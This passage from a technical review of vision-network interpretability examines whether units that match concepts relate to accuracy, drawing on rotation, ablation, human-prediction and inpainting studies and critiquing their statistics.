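The next layer still has access to the same information. If it used to compute a "bedroom" score as 0.5a + 2b, which was 5 for lamps and 20 for beds, it can get the same two scores from 1.77r₁ + 1.06r₂.

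With 256 units, a typical weight is about 1/√256 = 1/16, so each new unit contains a little of every original unit and seldom matches one concept well. Bau and colleagues found that the rotated layer detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original. They also tried partial rotations, and the more they rotated the layer, the fewer distinct concepts it detected.

In a follow-up, Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested whether a network can also learn from rotated units. They froze an AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained its fully connected layers from scratch on Places365. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with rotated ones, compared with 50.3% before retraining. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on a scene network and an ImageNet network. Both networks lost detectors, and the scene network, which started with more, lost more.

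Two networks can therefore be equally accurate but have very different numbers of detectors. However, ordinary training doesn't produce randomly rotated layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy and the number of detectors are correlated in ordinarily trained networks.

### Why concepts line up with single units

Training may favour single units over mixtures because of the ReLU, according to Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. A ReLU sets each unit's negative values to zero, so rotating the units first changes the result. In the two-unit example, a position with a = 20 and b = 0 becomes (14.1, −14.1) after the rotation, and a position with a = b = 10 becomes (14.1, 0). A ReLU turns both into (14.1, 0), so the next layer receives the same input for a strong response to a lamp as for a weaker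 response to both a lamp and a bed. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by undoing the rotation before any further step.

Godfrey and colleagues prove that the next layer can fully reverse a change made before a ReLU only if the change reorders the units or multiplies each by a positive number. In experiments on a small five-layer CNN, they changed the units just before a ReLU and then trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. Consistent with the proof, random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than reordering and rescaling did.

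They then repeated Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment on three ImageNet networks. A ResNet adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input and normally applies a ReLU to the sum.

| Network | ReLU after the sum | Interpretable units after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Fewer |
| ResNet-50, modified | No | About the same |
| ConvNeXt | No | More |

The two networks without this ReLU also had far fewer units that matched a concept. With only one network of each kind, the rise in ConvNeXt could have other causes, but the comparison between the two ResNets is fairly well controlled. The lack of this ReLU may also help explain why Network Dissection's labels for ConvNeXt-Base changed so often when researchers resampled the probe images. If concepts do not correspond to single units in that network, several labels may fit a unit about equally badly.

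The number of detectors therefore depends partly on where a designer puts the ReLUs, so it is a poor basis for comparing the accuracy of different architectures, or even how much information about concepts they represent.

### Changing how a network is trained

Bau and colleagues also trained several versions of AlexNet on Places205. One used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training to keep their average and spread similar across batches of images. Another left out dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. Three more used the original training setup with different random starting weights.

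| Version | Accuracy | Detectors compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Three repeats | About 50.0% | Similar number |
| Batch normalisation | 50.5% | Significantly fewer |
| No dropout | 49.2% | Fewer for objects, more for textures |

Batch normalisation made the network slightly more accurate but much less interpretable. Without dropout, accuracy and the number of object detectors both fell. So even within one architecture, accuracy and interpretability don't always rise and fall together. The differences in accuracy are small, and there was only one network for each change, but the three repeats were similar, which suggests that the large fall in detectors was not due to the starting weights.

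Bau and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations, which makes it easy for the network to rotate its units during training. This is only partly convincing, because batch normalisation rescales each unit separately and doesn't remove the correlations between units, as true whitening would. The ReLUs also still favour single units.

Widening AlexNet greatly increased the number of detectors but barely changed accuracy. When Bau and colleagues removed the network's fully connected layers and tripled the last convolutional layer to 768 units, that layer detected many more concepts, but accuracy on Places365 was about 0.5 percentage points lower than the standard network's. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. In a version by Zhou, Bau and colleagues that also tripled most of the earlier layers, accuracy was about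 0.5 points higher.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues rank architectures by the number of different concepts detected, with ResNet first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They acknowledge that this count may favour large networks. The scene-trained ResNet's detectors covered about twice as many different objects as the AlexNet's, but its last layer had 2,048 units, eight times as many, so the AlexNet covered about four times as many objects per unit. VGG had the most different concepts per unit of the architectures they compared.

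### Accuracy on a new task

The best evidence for a positive link comes from testing networks on tasks they weren't trained for. Bau and colleagues ran photographs from an action-recognition dataset, with 40 classes such as gardening and fishing, through many networks. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer. The classifiers generally identified the actions more accurately when the network had more kinds of object detector.

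Zhou, Bau and colleagues found the same on three more datasets, two of scenes and one of objects. Neither study gives a correlation coefficient.

In both studies, the networks form two clusters. Those trained with human labels have many object detectors and high accuracy. Those trained on tasks that need no labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or adding colour to grey ones, have many texture detectors, few object detectors and lower accuracy. These clusters produce a positive correlation even if detectors and accuracy are unrelated within each one, just as the split between indoor and outdoor scenes could in the 16-scene experiment. Human labels could improve both the detectors and the accuracy without either affecting the other.

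ResNet-152 is an exception to the trend. The version trained on ImageNet was the most accurate network on the action photographs, but it had fewer kinds of object detector than the version trained on Places365. Bau and colleagues suggest that it also matters whether a network's concepts suit the new task. The later results support this, since networks trained on scenes did better on the scene datasets and networks trained on ImageNet did better on the object dataset.

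The rotation experiment limits what can be concluded from this correlation. Rotating ResNet-152's last layer should remove most of its detectors but leave its accuracy on the action photographs unchanged, because a linear classifier can undo a rotation as easily as a network's next layer can. The detectors are probably a sign that a network has learned useful information about objects, but a classifier doesn't need that information to be in single units.

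### Can people predict what activates a unit?

Detector counts also depend on the list of annotated concepts. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) avoided the list by testing whether people could predict a unit's behaviour. Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs they thought activated the unit more, a task in which random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

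The study covered 767 units in seven CNNs and two vision transformers. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. About 30 people judged each unit. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million.

When the examples were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, from 2014. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, with no visible relation to people's scores. When the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit, people did worse on the more accurate networks.

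These results are compatible with the finding that deeper networks detect more concepts, because the two measures differ. The detector count is the number of different concepts that a layer's units detect, so extra units can raise it. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over randomly chosen units, so having more units did not in itself raise a network's score.

The 80% figure also makes the units look easier to understand than they are, because the new photographs were the ones in ImageNet that activated each unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation, and people's scores fell sharply. With synthetic examples, the scores fell almost to chance.

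Another problem with the task is that people can choose the right photograph without knowing what the unit responds to, by noticing that the other one resembles the weakly activating examples. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Without this shortcut, people should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32.

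In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the ranking reverses. That conclusion depends on the method of correction. ResNet-50 had less room above its baseline, and as a share of the room available, the two networks are practically equal, at (83 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6) = 0.569 for ViT-B/32. With either method, small differences between networks in the 2023 study are weak evidence, so its finding of no clear gain from accuracy still holds.

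Colin and colleagues also ran a new study on six vision transformers, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of units. Participants saw examples of a feature and then, instead of choosing between two photographs, either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image or described it in words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

Four of the models were general-purpose models, such as CLIP and DINOv2, and two were ordinary classifiers trained on labelled images. The larger classifier, about the same size as the general-purpose models, scored 86 on the clicking task, where chance is 50. The general-purpose models scored from 71 to about 80, although they had higher ImageNet accuracy.

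Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance, and describe the two as largely "orthogonal". But with six models, a correlation had to be stronger than about ±0.8 to be significant by their test. The correlations between interpretability and accuracy in classification and segmentation were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so the results are also compatible with a fairly strong negative relation. The models were transformers, so the results may not apply to CNN feature maps.

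### Single feature maps

The evidence for a link is more favourable within one network. For each of the 512 units in their ResNet-18, Mu and Andreas compared the IoU of its best-matching formula of up to ten concepts with the network's accuracy on the images where that unit was active. The correlation was 0.31, so IoU accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between units. The correlation was stronger with longer formulas.

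The same analysis of a language model gave a correlation of −0.60, so the better a formula described a unit, the less accurate the model tended to be when that unit was active. The model's task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were mostly single words and parts of speech, but they also included how many words the two sentences shared.

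Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the available concepts. The image annotations name things that matter for recognising scenes, so a unit that matches them is probably responding to something useful. Judging whether one sentence implies another takes more than spotting words, so a unit that can be described well by a few words is probably relying on a crude shortcut. One unit responded to "nobody" in the second sentence and pushed the model towards answering "contradiction". When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model wrongly gave that answer. They conclude that well-explained units can go with high or low accuracy, depending on which concepts the researcher searches for.

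Another explanation for the image result is that well-explained units are active on easier classes. Suppose the network correctly classifies 80% of ski slopes and 40% of shops. A unit that closely matches "snow" will be active mostly on ski slopes, so accuracy on the images that activate it will be near 80%. A unit that responds to cluttered shelves may match no formula well, and accuracy on the images that activate it will be near 40%. Many pairs like this would produce a positive correlation between how well a unit is explained and accuracy, even if the network did no better within each class when the well-explained unit was active.

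This is plausible because IoU tends to be higher for large, uniform things such as snow, and snowy mountains were among the easiest scenes to classify in the 16-scene experiment.

The p-value, below 10⁻¹³, doesn't help to decide between the explanations. It shows that the correlation would be unlikely to arise by chance if the 512 units were independent. They aren't independent, because many of them are active on the same kinds of image. With single-word labels, for example, 15 units were matched to "pool table" and 12 to "house".

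The language result could have a similar explanation. The shortcuts exist because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" usually go with contradiction in the dataset, and Mu and Andreas measured accuracy on sentence pairs from the same dataset. A unit that detects such a word should therefore often push the model towards the right answer. If accuracy is still lower when well-explained units are active, those units may be responding to harder sentence pairs.

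A simple test of Mu and Andreas's explanation would be to compare images within each class. If the explanation is right, the network should classify ski slopes that activate the snow unit more accurately than ski slopes that don't. But a blurred or badly lit photograph might both fail to activate the unit and be hard to classify. They propose a stronger test, which is to reward a network during training for having units that match concepts and see whether its accuracy improves.

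## Does removing a concept's feature maps change the decision?

Removing a few units that match a scene's typical objects can leave a network almost unable to recognise that scene, while barely changing its accuracy across all scenes. The evidence comes from ablation, which means setting a unit's output to zero and running the same photographs through the network again.

Testing the network on the same photographs with and without a unit avoids the main problem with Mu and Andreas's correlation, which is that well-explained units may be active on easier classes. Each photograph is equally easy in both runs, so any change in the answer comes from removing the unit. Removing a unit also shows whether later layers use it. Suppose a network computes its "ski resort" score as 3a + 0b, where unit a responds to mountains and unit b to snow. Both units are active on ski resorts, so both correlate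 with the right answer, but removing b doesn't change the score.

### Class selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the ones a network needs most. They measured this with a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

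Here μ_max is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity on all the other classes. A unit active for only one class scores 1, and a unit equally active for every class scores 0.

Class selectivity and concept matching measure different things. Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten scene classes, and one unit matches "tree" with an IoU of 1. Its average activity is 8 in each of four outdoor classes and 0 in the six indoor ones. Then μ_rest is 24/9 = 2.67, and the selectivity is (8 − 2.67)/(8 + 2.67) = 0.5, so the unit is only moderately selective. A unit that responds to several unrelated things found only in kitchens would have a selectivity of 1 and might match no concept.

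Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and recorded the change in the network's loss, a measure of error averaged over all test images. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from removal was only 0.095. In an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective feature maps were also no more important than others.

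The same study found that networks that generalise well depend less on individual units. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. As units were removed, the five networks that did best on new images kept their accuracy longer than the five that did worst. They suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, and that studying such units could be misleading. But they warned that they had not measured selectivity for features, so their results may not apply to units that match concepts.

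### One unit and a few classes

Removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing the average over hundreds of classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured the fall in accuracy for each class separately. They removed a unit that responds to beds from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

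These figures are consistent because every class has the same number of test images, so the overall fall is the average of the falls in the 365 classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute (23 + 15)/365 ≈ 0.1 points, about half of the total.

Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the class "waterfall" by 50 points, and also lowered it for "fountain" and "hot spring". For more than half of the units in the layer, removal lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes for each unit will exaggerate its effect somewhat, since a few classes may lose accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing random mixtures of units, made with the same kind of rotation as in Network Dissection. The largest drops in class accuracy were smaller for the mixtures than for single units, so chance does not explain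 the whole effect.

They also removed units one at a time, choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy for the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy. But removing a more selective unit tended to do more damage to the class it affected most. Removing units with a higher concept IoU also did more damage to the worst-affected class, though this relationship was weaker. They suggest that units that match concepts contribute to many classes, which is plausible for concepts such as beds and trees.

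Concept scores can also help to predict which class a unit matters to most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets and tested it on the units of two others. The classifier named the right class for 38.67% of the test units when it used each unit's IoU with every concept. Class selectivity gave 38.08%. The researchers report that concept scores did better, but with 512 units in the test, the difference is only about three units. Both results are far above random guessing, which would be right for one or two units.

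### The units behind "ski resort"

Bau and colleagues (2020) removed larger groups of units from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each scene, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on training images. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on new images, so that units ranked highly by luck would not inflate the result.

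For a single scene, they measured balanced accuracy in telling that scene from all the others. The table shows the results for ski resorts.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

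Network Dissection had matched the four most important units to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which a person might well list when asked what a ski resort looks like.

The two-way scores make the damage look smaller than it is. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, a score of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resort photographs, 64.0% means about 28%, and 53.5% means about 7%.

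The last row shows that 20 units hold most of the information the network needs to distinguish ski resorts from other scenes. The network can no longer distinguish most of the other scenes from one another, but confusing a kitchen with a bedroom doesn't count as an error in the two-way test.

The 20 units also help the network recognise scenes other than ski resorts. Removing them lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Misclassifying every ski resort photograph would have lowered it by at most 1/365, or 0.27 points, so most of the loss came from other scenes. Units for snow, mountains and trees are presumably useful for many outdoor scenes.

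Bau and colleagues repeated the ski resort experiment for all 365 scenes and found a similar pattern. Removing each scene's 20 most important units left an average two-way accuracy of 53.0%. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.6 points.

### Do important units match concepts better?

For each unit, Bau and colleagues counted the scenes for which it was among the four most important units. With 365 scenes and 512 units, the average was almost three scenes per unit. Units that were important for more scenes had a higher IoU with their best-matching concept than units that were important for one scene or none.

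This is the most direct evidence that a good concept score goes with a role in the network's decisions. However, some units may do very little. A unit that responds weakly and erratically would match no concept and matter to no scene, and enough such units would produce part of the relationship. Comparing only the units that are important for at least one scene would show whether the relationship holds among units the network clearly uses.

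The result also concerns how many scenes depend on a unit, not how strongly any one scene depends on it, so a unit could be essential to a single scene and still match no annotated concept. The result agrees with Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' finding that units with a large effect on an object's score were more likely than others to respond to that object's parts.

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) used one photograph of a Birman cat and reconstructed an image from each unit separately. It ranked the units by the share of each reconstruction's energy (the sum of its squared values) that fell on the cat's tail. Removing the highest-ranked units affected the network's predictions more than removing the lowest-ranked ones, and the ranking from this one photograph also worked for the other Birman images. This supports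 a link between what a unit represents and how it affects predictions, but a test on one part of one breed can't show how general the link is.

Researchers can also remove a named concept that is spread over many units. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) did this in a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, where each concept is a learned direction, or mixture of activations. The effects were modest. Removing the single most influential concept changed 5.9% of the model's answers on 100 ImageNet classes, and removing the top ten changed 16.9%.

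### Does a network need selective units at all?

Ablation shows what a trained network relies on, but a network trained differently might not need the same units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training objective:

loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

Training reduces the loss, so a positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. Twenty networks were trained for each value of α.

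In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Lowering selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, and below about 0.10 it was worse. Even the weakest reward for selectivity tested lowered accuracy, and the strongest lowered it to about 25%.

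Two other networks, both trained on CIFAR-10, did not improve when selectivity fell, but they lost little accuracy. One, a ResNet-20, kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 and lost only about 2 points when selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units into mixtures of units, as a rotation does, instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures and found that the penalty had generally reduced their selectivity too. But in the last two convolutional layers, where object detectors are most common, the highest selectivity they could recover stayed much the same.

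These results are good evidence that a CNN can classify well without highly class-selective units, but they don't show that it can do so without units that match concepts. The tree unit in the earlier example could become less class-selective by becoming useful for more kinds of scene, while still matching trees just as well. Applying the same method to concept matching would mean rewarding or penalising IoU during training, which is close to what Mu and Andreas proposed.

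### What ablation leaves open

If removing the "snow" unit makes a network fail on ski resorts, the network was using the unit, but not necessarily to detect snow. The unit might respond to any large white area, and removing it would have the same effect. The "snow" label comes from the overlap score, so it is only as reliable as that score.

Bau and colleagues found that a "bed" unit can be active where there is no bed. They altered the pixels of a ski resort photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but enough for the network to classify it as a bedroom. Activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, people's heads and sofas at places where the photograph showed none of these. In 1,000 such attacks, the units that changed most were those important to the original class and the new one, which supports the importance rankings.

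A small effect is also hard to interpret, because other units may compensate. Suppose a network recognises a ski resort whenever its snow evidence is at least 5, and each of two snow units supplies 6. Removing either unit leaves enough evidence, so each seems unimportant, but removing both leaves none. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found this pattern in a network trained on handwritten digits. Removing two units together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The network had only 30 hidden units and no convolutional layers, so the size of the effect may differ in a large CNN.

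Redundancy also depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues applied 50% dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, no single unit mattered as much to any class, and far fewer of the layer's units matched concepts.

Fixing a unit at zero may put the network in a state that never occurred in training. A photograph full of skiers and slopes would normally make some snow units respond. If they are all fixed at zero, some errors may come from this unusual combination rather than from the lost information. The replacement value also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing feature maps at their average value did more damage than fixing them at zero. This may be because a unit that responds to something rare is normally at or near zero, so fixing it at its average adds a weak signal to every image.

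Retraining after ablation reduces this problem, but it tests whether the network can learn to manage without the removed filters, not whether it was using them before. Meyes and colleagues removed up to 80% of the filters in one layer of VGG-19, and a single round of retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. Bau and colleagues did not retrain, so their results apply to the network as originally trained.

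### Hiding the concept in the image

Another test leaves the network intact and removes the concept from the photograph. If the network no longer classifies the photograph as a ski resort once the snow is removed, the original classification depended on something in the snowy region. This test avoids the uncertainty about a unit's label, but it doesn't identify the units involved.

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026) automated the procedure in *OCCAM*. A vision-language model lists the concepts in a photograph, a segmentation model outlines each one, and an inpainting model fills the outlined area with plausible surroundings. They tested two CNNs and a vision transformer on 15,380 images from Broden, and measured how much of its original confidence in its answer each network lost when a concept was removed.

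| Network | Average fall per concept | Largest fall in each image, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 47% | 94% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 50% | 96% |

In most photographs, then, the network depended heavily on at least one named region. But the figures exaggerate how much networks depend on particular concepts. The falls in confidence are relative, so a drop from 0.04 to 0.02 counts as much as one from 0.9 to 0.45. A rise in confidence counts as zero, which raises the average fall and hides any concept that was misleading the network, as Xie and colleagues suspected some common concepts were.

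The size of the hidden region is a problem here as well. Russo and colleagues excluded a region only if it covered at least 99% of the image, so some edits may have removed nearly everything. For the class "macaw", hiding the "parrot" or "tropical bird" lowered confidence a lot, while hiding the beak or eye had little effect. Hiding the parrot removes the whole bird, including its beak and eyes, so the large drop is unsurprising. Hiding an equal area elsewhere in the image would make the comparison fairer, as it would for Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' blacked-out parts.

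Inpainting may also add a concept while removing another. For example, replacing snow with grass can turn a ski slope into a meadow. Russo and colleagues found that the edited images as a set were statistically very close to the originals, so obvious flaws in the edits are unlikely to explain the results. However, comparing whole sets can't show that each edit changed only the intended concept. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), a study of models that describe images in words, used a better check by repeating the edits with a second, very different inpainting model. This produced 1,306 new scenes, and the study's main result held.

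*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) removed concepts from photographs and measured how much the probability of the class fell and how much the concept's importance, estimated from the network's activations, changed. The two measurements had a rank correlation of 0.656 across several classifiers. This is fairly strong, but some agreement is to be expected because both come from the same network's response to the same edited photograph.

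Removing a concept from an image can also test whether a unit's label is right. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from photographs of scenes. In a ResNet-50, activity in the units labelled "volcano" and "steam train" fell almost to zero. These are selected examples, and they report that the editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or left visible flaws. If a unit stays active after a poor edit, the cause could be either the edit or a wrong label.

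Hiding a concept in the image, both before and after ablating its unit, would test the whole path from concept to unit to decision. Suppose hiding the snow lowers the "ski resort" score by 30 points in the intact network, but by only 5 points once the researcher has removed the snow unit. Most of the snow's effect on the score would then depend on that unit. If hiding the snow still lowered the score by 30 points, the snow would be affecting the score by another route, even if the unit had a high IoU.
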